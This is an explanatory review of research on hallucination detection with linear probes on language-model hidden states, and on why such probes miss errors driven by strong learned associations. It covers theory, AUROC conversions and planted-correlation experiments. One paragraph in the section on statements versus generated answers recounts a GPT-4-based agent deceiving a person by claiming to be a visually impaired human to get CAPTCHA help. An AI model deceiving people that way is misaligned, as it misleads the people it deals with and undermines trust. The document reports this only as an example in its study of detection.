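# Detecting false answers from a language model's hidden states, and why linear probes miss errors driven by strong associations

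## How a probe on hidden states flags a false answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It answers almost any factual question fluently, even when it is wrong, and researchers commonly call the wrong answers hallucinations. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from one hidden state how likely the answer is to be false. Such probes catch many of the errors a model makes when it hasn't learned the relevant fact, but since 2025 several research groups have found them much weaker on errors that come from a strong learned association.

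Some false answers come from a shortcut association, a statistical link in the training text that usually points to the right answer but does not determine it. Suppose a user asks where a little-known chemist named Ivanov was born, and the chemist comes from Toronto. The model answers Russia, because most people with that kind of surname in its training text come from there. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds its experiments around this pattern and illustrates it with surnames ending in "kov". The same kind of error occurs with famous people. A model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that his name and Chicago often occur together in the training text. That association would give the right answer if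 the question were where he taught law.

Cheang and colleagues contrast the Obama case with plain ignorance. A model that has stored almost nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston may complete the same sentence by guessing "Portland". The computation behind a guess can differ from the computation behind a remembered fact, and a probe detects such differences.

### Building the probe

A probe learns from labeled examples. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, start from questions with known answers, such as the capital of Connecticut, and let the model answer in its own words. They label each answer correct or false by comparing it with the reference answer, and leave out refusals. Labeling takes care because a right answer can be worded in many ways. Cheang and colleagues use a standard tool to extract the name or date from the model's output and count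 the answer as correct if it matches the reference. A second language model judges the remaining answers, with instructions to ignore spelling errors, synonyms and hedges. The probe learns to predict these labels, including any that are wrong. The labels also apply only to the model that gave the answers, because another model would miss different questions.

The next step is to choose which hidden state to use. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. These models produce one hidden state per layer for each token, so a twenty-token answer has 640 to choose from. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that most earlier studies use the last token of the answer, because attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, lets that token draw on everything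 before it.

Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer and token and found that probes work best at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence. The signal is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at those answer tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer token raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7b-Instruct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the score rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* covers 12 models and three token positions and reports the same trends at each position, so the choice of token probably affects the level of a probe's score more than the pattern of its successes and failures.

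The classifier itself is usually logistic regression:

p(false) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe computes the probability that an answer is false as σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results, and σ maps the sum of w·h and b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a hidden state has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, which σ converts to a 73% probability that the answer is false. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the labels in the training set, but it doesn't change the language model.

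Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, get the weights in an even simpler way. They average the hidden states of true and false statements separately and use the difference between the two averages, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as the probe's direction. A high score on their probe means "true". They distrusted logistic regression because, if the hidden state also encodes another feature whose direction is not at right angles to that of truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. The resulting weights separate the training data well but don't point in the direction of truth.

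The remaining two settings are the layer the probe reads and the threshold score that separates answers labeled true from those flagged as false. Orgad and colleagues fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data, a set of examples used for neither training nor the final test. This is often a probe on a middle or later layer. The choice of threshold also affects accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell ran their classifier on sentences that the language model had written itself, and it labeled about 70% of them true although fewer than half were. With the usual threshold of 0.5, its accuracy at the best layer was 64%. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

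A probe can learn any feature of the hidden state that separates the two groups of training examples, including one that merely correlates with truth in those examples. Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed on kinds of task they had not been trained on, which would happen if they had learned such a feature. Cheang and colleagues argue that probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something.

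### From statements read to answers generated

The first studies mainly used statements supplied to a model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists an early example from 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues trained a small extra output on a model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell fed a model 6,084 true and false sentences they had composed on six topics. They trained a classifier on the hidden states from five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Using the language model's best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. Giving OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and having it classify the sentences in its text output gave about 54%.

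The same approach did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, with accuracies of 64% and 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that these sentences were less clearly true or false. For example, one sentence claimed that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, and their judges labeled it false, though it is true in winter.

The way the false statements were made suggests another reason. For most topics, a value in a true sentence was replaced with one from another row of a table, which produced sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The true sentences therefore join things that belong together and the false ones don't, so a classifier that measured only the strength of the association would score well. But when the model generates a false answer, it has ranked that answer as the likely continuation, and the association can be strong, as in the Obama case.

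Marks and Tegmark examined the hidden states of short factual sentences in LLaMA-2 models and found that true and false sentences separated along a straight line, most cleanly and most generally in the largest model. They also intervened on the hidden states to make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is better evidence than a correlation. But they warned that a mid-sized model might encode "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, where a larger one encodes truth. To check for this, they added negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though its words are closely associated. For LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a sentence and its truth correlated at 0.85 on plain statements about cities and at −0.63 on the negated ones, so a probe trained on both kinds cannot rely on probability alone. This remedy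 requires an experimenter who can write the sentences and negate them, and the answers a model produces in use do not come in such pairs.

Marks and Tegmark also distinguish errors, which a model outputs because it lacks the correct information, from lies, which it outputs although it apparently has that information. Their example of a lie is an agent built on GPT-4 that told a person it was a human with impaired vision, to get help with a CAPTCHA, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. When a model lies, the correct information is somewhere in the model, so a probe may be able to find it. A model that wrongly gives Ivanov's nationality as Russian may contain no information to the contrary. The false answers discussed below are mostly errors of this kind, although Azaria and Mitchell's title uses the word "lying".

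Language models are trained only to predict text, so it is not obvious why they would encode truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers one explanation. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far is true. A toy model with a single layer learned to do this in two phases. It first memorized individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on full-size pretrained models were consistent with this pattern. This explanation makes a truth signal plausible, but only for facts the model has memorized, and it has not memorized the relevant fact about Ivanov the chemist.

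### The rival detectors

Several other methods score an answer without a trained probe, and the studies in the following sections compare probes with them.

- *Token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Perplexity is the same information averaged over the answer, exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ) for n tokens, and a high value counts as a warning.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability.
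- *P(True)* comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The model gets its own answer back with the question whether it is true, and the score is the probability it puts on "True".
- *Agreement between samples* requires several runs on the same question with some randomness. Wang and colleagues define self-consistency as the share of ten runs that give the most common answer.
- *Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten answers that all mean Russia give 0, whatever their wording, and ten that split evenly over five countries give log 5, about 1.6.

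The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is an imperfect guide to its truth, because it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than that of a longer, true sentence saying that water is essential. Their classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 for truth and the true one 0.90.

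All five methods rely on signs of uncertainty. If a model mistakenly calls Ivanov Russian in all ten runs, with high probability each time, there is little uncertainty for them to detect. A probe could in principle do better, since a hidden state may hold information that does not show in the output. Orgad and colleagues' comparison on TriviaQA partly supports this. For Mistral-7b-Instruct, the probe scored 0.85, the best method based on token probabilities 0.75 and P(True) 0.74. For Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the probe's lead over token probability was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79. Neither comparison separates errors of association from other errors.

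### What an AUROC value means in use

The scores in the last paragraph are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. An AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Cheang and colleagues test on 200 false and 200 correct answers at a time, which gives 40,000 possible pairs. On errors that depend little on what the model has stored about the person in the question, their best probe for a Llama model reached 0.93, so it scored the false answer higher in about 37,200 pairs. The same type of probe reached 0.69, or about 27,600 pairs, on errors that draw heavily on that stored information, as in the Obama case.

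A value of 0.69 sounds like a detector that works somewhat less well. In use the gap is wider, because a system that flags answers needs a threshold, and users will not tolerate many false alarms. The conversion is easy if one assumes that the scores of false answers and those of correct answers both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The two averages then lie d standard deviations apart, with

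d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the threshold lets through 95% of the correct answers, it sits 1.645 standard deviations above their average, and the share of false answers it catches is Φ(d − 1.645).

| AUROC | d | False answers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 2.09 | about 67% |
| 0.69 | 0.70 | about 17% |

If 200 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the 800 correct answers, whatever its AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.93, it also flags about 134 of the false answers, so a user who sees a flag has good reason to check. With an AUROC of 0.69, it flags about 35 false answers and misses about 165, and more than half of its flags are on correct answers.

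Real scores need not follow a normal curve. Cheang and colleagues also measured the rates directly at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 87% of the errors that depend little on stored knowledge and flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. The normal curve for an AUROC of 0.93 predicts that it would catch only 74% at that false-positive rate. For association-driven errors, the probe caught 60% and flagged 32% of the correct answers, almost exactly as the curve for 0.69 predicts. The conversion from AUROC is therefore only approximate, and here it understates the difference in how well the probe detects the two kinds of error.

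### Why probes are attractive

Much of the interest in probes comes from how little computation they need. The model computes its hidden states anyway, and a linear probe adds one multiplication per entry. Agreement and semantic entropy require the model to answer the same question five or ten times, which takes a lot of computation when the answer is a page long. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained probes to assess the factuality of a long answer from a single sample.

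Alternatives to probes that need little computation do badly on long answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports that output probability and entropy alone do not reliably beat random guessing on such answers. Asking the model to judge its own claims is not much better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), this worked to some degree on short quiz answers but scored between 0.58 and 0.68 on long texts for two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The same study trained probes on the models' hidden states and found enough information in them to detect hallucinations. For a developer who wants to mark doubtful claims as the text is generated, a probe is therefore close to the only low-compute option that uses the model alone.

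## What theory predicts when an association is strong

Wang and colleagues published a short mathematical argument in November 2025, alongside their surname experiments, that suggests why a strong association could make a detector fail. The argument replaces the language model with a much simpler learner. It represents a question about a person as a point x on a high-dimensional sphere, and the answer as a label y, either +1 or −1. For example, +1 could mean "born in Russia" and −1 "born elsewhere". Points close together represent people with similar features, such as surnames with the same ending.

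The points lie evenly over the sphere, which has three regions:

- In the region C₊, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01.
- In the region C₋, these probabilities are reversed.
- In the noisy region, both labels are equally likely, so a learner can get them right only by memorizing each one.

C₊ and C₋ form the correlation region, which covers a share ρ of the sphere. The noisy region covers the rest, apart from thin strips at the boundaries that the calculations below ignore. A higher ρ means that the association covers more of the questions, while its strength stays at 99%. In the surname experiments, ρ is instead the probability that a surname fixes a person's attribute, so a higher ρ means a stronger association.

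The best prediction for a new point is the average label at that point, f*(x). In C₊ this is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, in C₋ it is −0.98, and in the noisy region it is 0. The sign of a trained model's output f(x) is its answer, and the absolute value is its confidence. The detector flags an answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues require every training example to pass the threshold, because the model was trained on those facts. They also require the model to adopt some correlations but not all.

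### Kernel regression

The learner in this model is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two points, and in the usual choices it is largest when they coincide and falls as they move apart. With n training examples, the prediction is a weighted sum:

f(x) = a₁·k(x, x₁) + a₂·k(x, x₂) + … + aₙ·k(x, xₙ)

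For example, suppose two training points have weights 1 and −1. A new point with similarity 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second gets f(x) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a fairly confident prediction of +1.

Training chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on the training labels plus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how rough f is. If λ is above zero, the method is called ridge regression, and f may miss individual labels because the penalty favors smoother functions. If λ is zero, f passes exactly through every training label and is the smoothest function that does so. Wang and colleagues focus on this "ridgeless" version because language models also have to store many individual facts.

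The kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades, also affects predictions. The wider it is, the farther a training example's influence reaches.

The paper proves results about the detector in three cases. In one, with a fixed bandwidth and a penalty, f approaches f* as the training set grows, so its confidence approaches 0.98 throughout the correlation region and 0 throughout the noisy region. This model breaks both requirements, because the detector passes every answer in the correlation region, whether or not the fact was in the training set, and flags even the training examples in the noisy region.

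The opposite case is a kernel so narrow that training points hardly ever fall within each other's range. The confidence at a training point is then k₀/(k₀ + λn), where k₀ is the similarity of a point to itself, and this is close to 1 if the penalty is small enough. At almost every new point the confidence is exactly 0, so detection is trivial. But the model has only memorized its training points. It gives no answer for almost any new person in C₊, although following the association would be right 99% of the time.

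The theorem for this case is slightly too strong in concluding that the model memorizes every training point. It requires the bandwidth to shrink faster than n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the sphere, but the closest pair among n random points is only about n^(−2/d) apart. A few training points may therefore still interfere with each other. This is not a problem when λ = 0, because f then passes through every label anyway.

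### Theorem 1

The main theorem covers a case between these two, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The model fits every training label exactly, including the random ones in the noisy region, and still predicts well everywhere else. One can picture f as a smooth surface close to f*, with a very thin spike at each training point whose label lies off that surface.

There are two known ways to get such a function. In the first, the dimension d of the sphere grows with the number of training examples n, so that n is roughly d^γ for some non-integer γ. In the second, the dimension stays fixed and the kernel is the sum of an ordinary kernel and a small, extremely narrow one, which produces the spikes.

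In either setting, Theorem 1 gives these bounds for a large enough training set:

|f(x)| ≥ 0.98 − U in the correlation region

|f(x)| ≤ U in the noisy region, with U = C₀ / (δ·n^α)

Here C₀ and α are positive constants, and the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over training sets. As n grows, U goes to zero. A detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts answers in the correlation region even when the model has never seen the person. More training data only brings the confidence closer to 0.98, so it does not help.

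### How far the proof reaches

The theorem states its bounds "for all x" in each region, but the proof allows exceptions for up to a share δ of inputs. It starts from earlier results on kernel interpolation, according to which the average squared gap between f and f* shrinks like n^(−2α). The average absolute gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as n^(−α). By Markov's inequality, the absolute gap at a randomly chosen input exceeds its average divided by δ with probability at most δ. If δ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5, the exceptions could in principle fill a tenth of the correlation region.

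Some exceptions are unavoidable for any large training set. About 1% of the training points in C₊ have the label −1. The function f equals −1 at each of these points and is close to 0.98 a short distance away. Since f is continuous, it must cross zero in between, and there the detector would flag the answer. The share of the sphere where this happens shrinks to zero as n grows, because δ can shrink slowly while U still goes to zero. The conclusion therefore holds for nearly every question, while the result for ridge regression holds for every input.

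The restriction to thresholds below 0.98 matters more. In the ridgeless case, |f(x)| is exactly 1 at every training point and about 0.98 at new points in the correlation region. With enough data, a threshold of 0.99 would pass all the training examples and flag nearly every new question, as a detector of unseen facts should. But most of the flagged answers may be correct. At ρ = 0.9, it would flag almost all of 1,000 new answers, although about 941 of them are correct. The threshold must also fall within a gap only 0.02 wide, which would vanish if the association held without exception.

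Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to neural networks, including the transformers used in language models. The extension relies on a known result that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it on squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Real language models have layers of finite width and a different training objective, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy. Wang and colleagues also trained small networks on the sphere data, and the AUROC of a confidence-based detector fell steadily as ρ rose, whether they trained all the layers or only the last one.

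The paper's theorems all concern the output f(x), and none covers probes on hidden states. The two can differ greatly. In the networks where only the last layer learns, the output depends on the training data, but the hidden layers keep their random initial weights and contain no trace of that data.

### Rarer errors, and a larger share of them missed

In this model, a confident answer about a new person counts as a hallucination, even though it is usually correct, because nothing in the training data about that person supports it. An output of 0.98 corresponds to a 99% probability of being correct, and 99% of such answers in the correlation region are correct, so the model is not overconfident. Because this definition of hallucination includes correct answers, a user who wants to know which answers are false needs a different measure.

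Suppose the model answers questions about people it has not seen, and the detector flags every answer in the noisy region and none in the correlation region. The detector then catches all the false answers in the noisy region, where half the answers are false, but misses all those in the correlation region, where 1% of answers are false.

| ρ | False answers missed | False answers caught | Share missed | AUROC |
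|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 250 | 2% | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | 15% | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | about 10 | 5 | 66% | 0.67 |

As the association covers more questions, the number of false answers falls from 255 to 59 and then to about 15. The number that the detector misses hardly changes, so it makes up a growing share of the false answers, passing one half when ρ reaches about 0.98. By this count, a broader association makes the model more accurate but the detector less useful.

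The AUROC column is calculated from the same counts. At ρ = 0, AUROC would be 0.5, because the model would have the same low confidence in every answer. As ρ increases, AUROC first rises because confidence helps to separate reliable answers from guesses, then falls once most of the remaining errors are confident ones. The steady decline in Wang and colleagues' small networks therefore probably depends on their definition of hallucination, which includes any answer about an unseen fact, even a correct one.

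The assumed 1% error rate also depends on which questions people ask. People may ask about someone because that person is unusual, and writers of difficult quizzes may look for questions whose obvious answer is wrong. If 20% of the questions in the correlation region were exceptions, a detector at ρ = 0.9 would miss 180 of 230 false answers, or 78%, with the same model. Estimates of how badly detectors fail can therefore vary widely depending on how a study chose its questions.

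### From output confidence to hidden states

The reasoning also applies to probes when the model is asked about people it has never seen, and this step needs no kernel theory. A hidden state is computed from the question and from what the model learned in training. In C₊, every new person has a 1% chance of being an exception, and neither the question nor the training data contains information about which new people are exceptions. A probe on any layer, linear or not, would therefore score 0.5 at telling false answers from correct ones within that region.

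This argument applies to Ivanov but not to Barack Obama. The training text mentions Honolulu many times, so a model that answers "Chicago" may still have some record of the right answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether its hidden state contains that record when it answers.

Language models seem to generalize across unknown subjects in a way that resembles the correlation region. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared 15 relations by how well a single linear map, plus a constant, predicts the matching answer from a model's representation of a subject. It then asked four models about subjects they had no evidence about. The models invented an answer, rather than refusing, more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A map that works for all known subjects also produces a plausible value for an unknown one,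 which would explain the pattern. But the study shows only a correlation and does not test whether such answers are harder to detect.

Ravfogel and colleagues use a toy transformer to develop a theory of hidden states themselves. In their model, every subject x has one usual attribute g(x), and a statement pairs x with some attribute y. The statement is true if y = g(x), so "true" means that y is the attribute that usually appears with x in the training data.

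The toy model separates true statements from false ones by cancellation. The subject x adds a vector for g(x) and subtracts one for x. The attribute y adds a vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts one for y. These four terms cancel in pairs only if the statement is true, so with all the weights set to 1, the squared length of their sum is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. A normalization step then rescales the whole hidden state to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization no linear separator exists at that position.

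The truth signal in this model is thus a comparison between the stated attribute and the stored one. When a language model writes its own answer, the stated attribute is usually the one it has just retrieved. If a misleading association determined what it retrieved, the two would still match, and a probe relying on this mechanism would classify the answer as true. Ravfogel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their toy model cannot test it because it has only one relation and one correct attribute per subject. It therefore contains neither a person linked to two cities nor a surname that many people share.

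### A two-feature illustration

According to the sphere argument, probes should do no better than chance on association errors, but they do somewhat better. A small example can show how a probe can have a little useful information and still use it poorly. The example is invented for this report, with numbers chosen to imitate the AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues measured on a Llama model.

Suppose a hidden state has just two features, a weak truth feature and recall strength, which is how strongly the answer draws on what the model has stored about the subject. Associated errors are false answers that draw heavily on stored information, as in the Obama case, and unassociated errors are guesses that do not. Each feature varies independently around its mean with a variance of 1.

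| Kind of answer | Mean recall strength | Mean of the truth feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | +0.35 |
| Associated error | 2 | −0.35 |
| Unassociated error | 0 | −0.35 |

Associated errors differ from correct answers only in the truth feature, by 0.7 standard deviations. The best linear detector for them uses only that feature and reaches an AUROC of Φ(0.7/√2) = 0.69. Unassociated errors differ in both features, by √(2² + 0.7²) = 2.12 standard deviations in total, so the best linear detector for them reaches 0.93. But these are two different detectors, and a developer who doesn't know which kind of error an answer might contain has to train one probe for both.

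A standard way to train the probe is the linear discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the average correct and the average false answer and Σ is the covariance within the two groups. In this example, the formula divides the difference in each feature by that feature's variance. The training set has equal numbers of correct and false answers, and 16% of the false ones are associated errors, as in Cheang and colleagues' data (1,406 of 8,787).

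The average recall strength of the false answers is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, which is 1.68 below that of the correct answers. Because the false answers mix two kinds, the variance of recall strength within the groups averages 1.27. The probe therefore gives recall strength a weight of 1.68/1.27 = 1.32 and the truth feature a weight of 0.70. Recall strength has the larger weight, but it adds only noise when the probe scores associated errors. The distance between their scores and those of correct answers falls from 0.7 standard deviations to 0.33, and the AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The AUROC for unassociated errors stays at 0.93.

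On a test set with the same mixture, the overall AUROC is 0.16 × 0.59 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.88. A developer who saw only that figure would think the probe worked well. But at a threshold that flags 5% of correct answers, the probe would catch about 113 of 168 unassociated errors and 3 of 32 associated ones.

Changing the training data helps only to a point. The table below shows how the same kind of probe performs as the share of associated errors rises in training but stays at 16% in the test mixture.

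| Associated errors among the false training answers | AUROC on associated errors | AUROC on unassociated errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 16% | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The overall score hardly changes as the share of associated errors in training rises from 0% to 50%, so a developer who tunes a probe on that score has almost no reason to include more of them. Even if all the errors in training are associated errors, the probe cannot exceed 0.69 on them, because the truth feature is too weak.

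Some evidence supports treating a probe as a detector of differences between averages. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. A detector that used only the direction between the average factual and the average hallucinated hidden state had an AUROC of 0.83. When they removed that direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. Regularized logistic regression on the full hidden states reached 0.95, and none of the more complex single-layer designs they compared did better. If most false answers in a training set are guesses, the average hidden state for false answers is close to the average for guesses, and the direction between the factual and false averages mostly separates guesses from recalled answers.

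But Lee and colleagues worked with controlled pairs of factual and hallucinated answers and did not separate errors of association from other errors. The illustration also assumes a normal distribution, which their tests rejected in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

The illustration also assumes that a truth feature exists. An AUROC of 0.69 could come from such a feature, but it could equally come from associated errors having slightly lower recall strength than correct answers. In that case the probe would contain no information about truth, and it would do no better than chance on associations as strong as genuine memories.

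The illustration also doesn't match one of Cheang and colleagues' results. When they added associated errors to the training data, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. In the illustration it falls only to 0.91, even when half of the false training answers are associated errors. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and a probe trained on 2,000 answers has to estimate a weight for each. Training on a more varied set of errors may therefore lower the AUROC more than it does in the illustration, which has only two well-behaved features.

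## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

The theorems above do not cover probes on hidden states, but Wang and colleagues tested such probes in experiments. They invented a population in which they could set the strength of the surname association, trained language models on data about it, and measured how well several detectors worked at each strength.

### The population and the models

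The population consists of 20,000 invented people. Each has a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and city of work. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, and works for UnitedHealth Group in Minnetonka.

A fixed rule links each surname to one value of an attribute, such as a birthplace, and applies to each person with probability ρ. At ρ = 0 the surname gives no information about the birthplace, and at ρ = 1 everyone called Howell was born in the same town.

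The pretraining data covers the first 10,000 people, and the other 10,000 never appear in training. Wang and colleagues wrote up each person in the first group with 50 text templates and passed over the data four times, so each model was trained on text about each person 200 times. These people appear about equally often, so none is more famous than the others. The models then learned to answer questions from 30 question-and-answer pairs about each of the first 5,000 people.

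One set of models uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The paper lists 14 sizes, from 11 million to 1.06 billion parameters. These models started from random weights and were trained only on the planted data, so any link they make between Howell and Camden must come from that data.

Wang and colleagues also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an openly available model already trained on ordinary text. They had another language model rewrite the invented biographies in more natural prose, and mixed them with web pages. The question-and-answer training covered all 10,000 people this time. This setup is more realistic because the planted association competes with everything else the model has learned.

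The models learned the planted correlation in both cases. When Wang and colleagues asked about people who were not in the training data, the models gave the surname rule's answer more often as ρ rose.

### The detection test

The test for the models trained from scratch uses 2,000 people from the pretraining data and 2,000 unseen people, made by changing only the middle name of each. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Yasmin Howell, who does not exist. The model answers a question about where each person was born, and the detector has to separate answers about the known people, which count as factual, from answers about the unseen people, which count as hallucinated.

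Because only the middle name changes, both groups contain the same first names and surnames, so a detector can't succeed by learning that some surnames are more suspect than others. It needs some trace of whether this combination of names appeared in the model's training data.

The SmolLM2 test makes a looser comparison, between 2,000 people from the question-and-answer training and 2,000 random people who are not in the training data. Detection got worse as ρ rose in both tests, so the close resemblance between names in the first test can't fully explain the decline.

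Wang and colleagues describe several detectors besides perplexity, entropy and agreement between samples:

- *Window entropy* is entropy computed over a few neighboring tokens at a time, to pick up brief moments of uncertainty.
- *Attention score* is computed from the model's attention patterns, and a higher score counts as a warning.
- *Self-confidence* is a number that the model states when the prompt asks how sure it is.
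- *Linear probes* read either the last token or the average over all tokens, in the question or in the answer.

A probe on the question uses the hidden state from before the model has written anything. It can detect whether the person is familiar, and perhaps which answer the model will give, but it cannot use the written answer itself. Probing the question is enough for this test because the label depends entirely on who the question is about.

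### Detection falls as the correlation rises

Wang and colleagues report three measures for each detector: AUROC, accuracy, and the share of hallucinated answers caught when the detector flags at most 5% of factual answers. Random guessing would score 0.5, 50% and 5%. As ρ rose, all three measures fell for both the linear probes and the methods that rely on output confidence, in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2.

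The paper plots these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is clear, but we can't quote an exact AUROC for a given ρ. The abstract's claim that existing detectors "fundamentally fail" is stronger than a steady decline alone would justify. For example, a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would be much less useful but still better than chance.

The paper's main text and appendix also differ on which layer's probe the main graphs show. The appendix gives layer 21 as a representative example. Among the 14 GPT-2-like configurations, only the two largest, with 24 and 32 layers, have a layer 21, so the label cannot be correct for a smaller model trained from scratch. The choice of layer matters because planting a correlation might move the useful signal to another layer. A curve for one fixed layer would then overstate the loss for a developer who chose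 the best layer at each ρ. The appendix's separate plots of the probe results for each value of ρ are better evidence on this point.

Wang and colleagues call these hallucinations "immune to model scaling". The largest model with planted correlations has only 1.7 billion parameters, so their only evidence that the claim holds for much larger systems comes from the paper's tests with real questions, which a later section covers.

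### When the wording of the question carries the correlation

The effect might depend on the surname being part of the person's identity, so Wang and colleagues ran another version that put the correlation in the form of the question instead. During question-and-answer training, questions about an additional attribute, profession, used one fixed template with probability ρ_style and otherwise a template chosen at random from all those available. The architecture and training settings stayed the same.

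With no style correlation, perplexity separated known from unseen people almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. Models of this kind can therefore make the distinction when no shortcut is present. Perplexity's AUROC collapsed as the correlation grew, and most of the other detectors also got worse.

The mechanism is less clear than with surnames. According to the description, the template goes with questions about profession in general. The model could then infer from the template what kind of answer to give, but not which profession to name, so it is harder to see why it should become so confident about a person it doesn't know. If the template went with one particular profession, the model could infer an answer from the wording whether or not it knew the person.

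Raising ρ_style also means that the model trains on profession questions in fewer wordings. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) note in *How do language models learn facts?* that varied wording is crucial for a model to learn a fact rather than memorize a sentence. Their remark is about the biographies, not the questions, but it suggests that part of the decline could come from weaker recall of the known people.

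*Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that language models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area, and that this association can sometimes override the prompt's meaning. This makes it more plausible that the style experiment reflects what happens in ordinary training, although the paper is about how models respond to instructions, not whether a probe can catch their errors.

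### Unseen does not mean false

Experiments that plant a correlation can show that it makes detection worse, which studies of natural errors cannot. Those studies have to find associations that already exist, and a question with a strong association may also be about a more famous person or have a shorter answer. Here, the experimenter changes only the correlation strength, ρ, so when detection falls steadily as ρ rises, the planted correlation is the cause.

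The labels limit what the experiment can show. As in the sphere model, every answer about an unseen person counts as a hallucination, since someone like Gracie Yasmin Howell has no birthplace to check the answer against. The detector therefore has to separate people who appeared in the training data from people who did not. This is the same as separating correct answers from false ones only if the model is right about everyone in its training data and wrong about everyone else.

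That condition nearly holds at ρ = 0 and fails badly at ρ = 0.9. The 10,000 people left out of training still have assigned birthplaces, which a model can guess correctly. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces, and people not assigned one by the surname rule get one at random. If a model uses the rule to answer questions about 1,000 of these left-out people at ρ = 0.9, about 901 answers will be correct. The known-versus-unseen labels would mark all 1,000 answers as hallucinations, although only about 99 are false.

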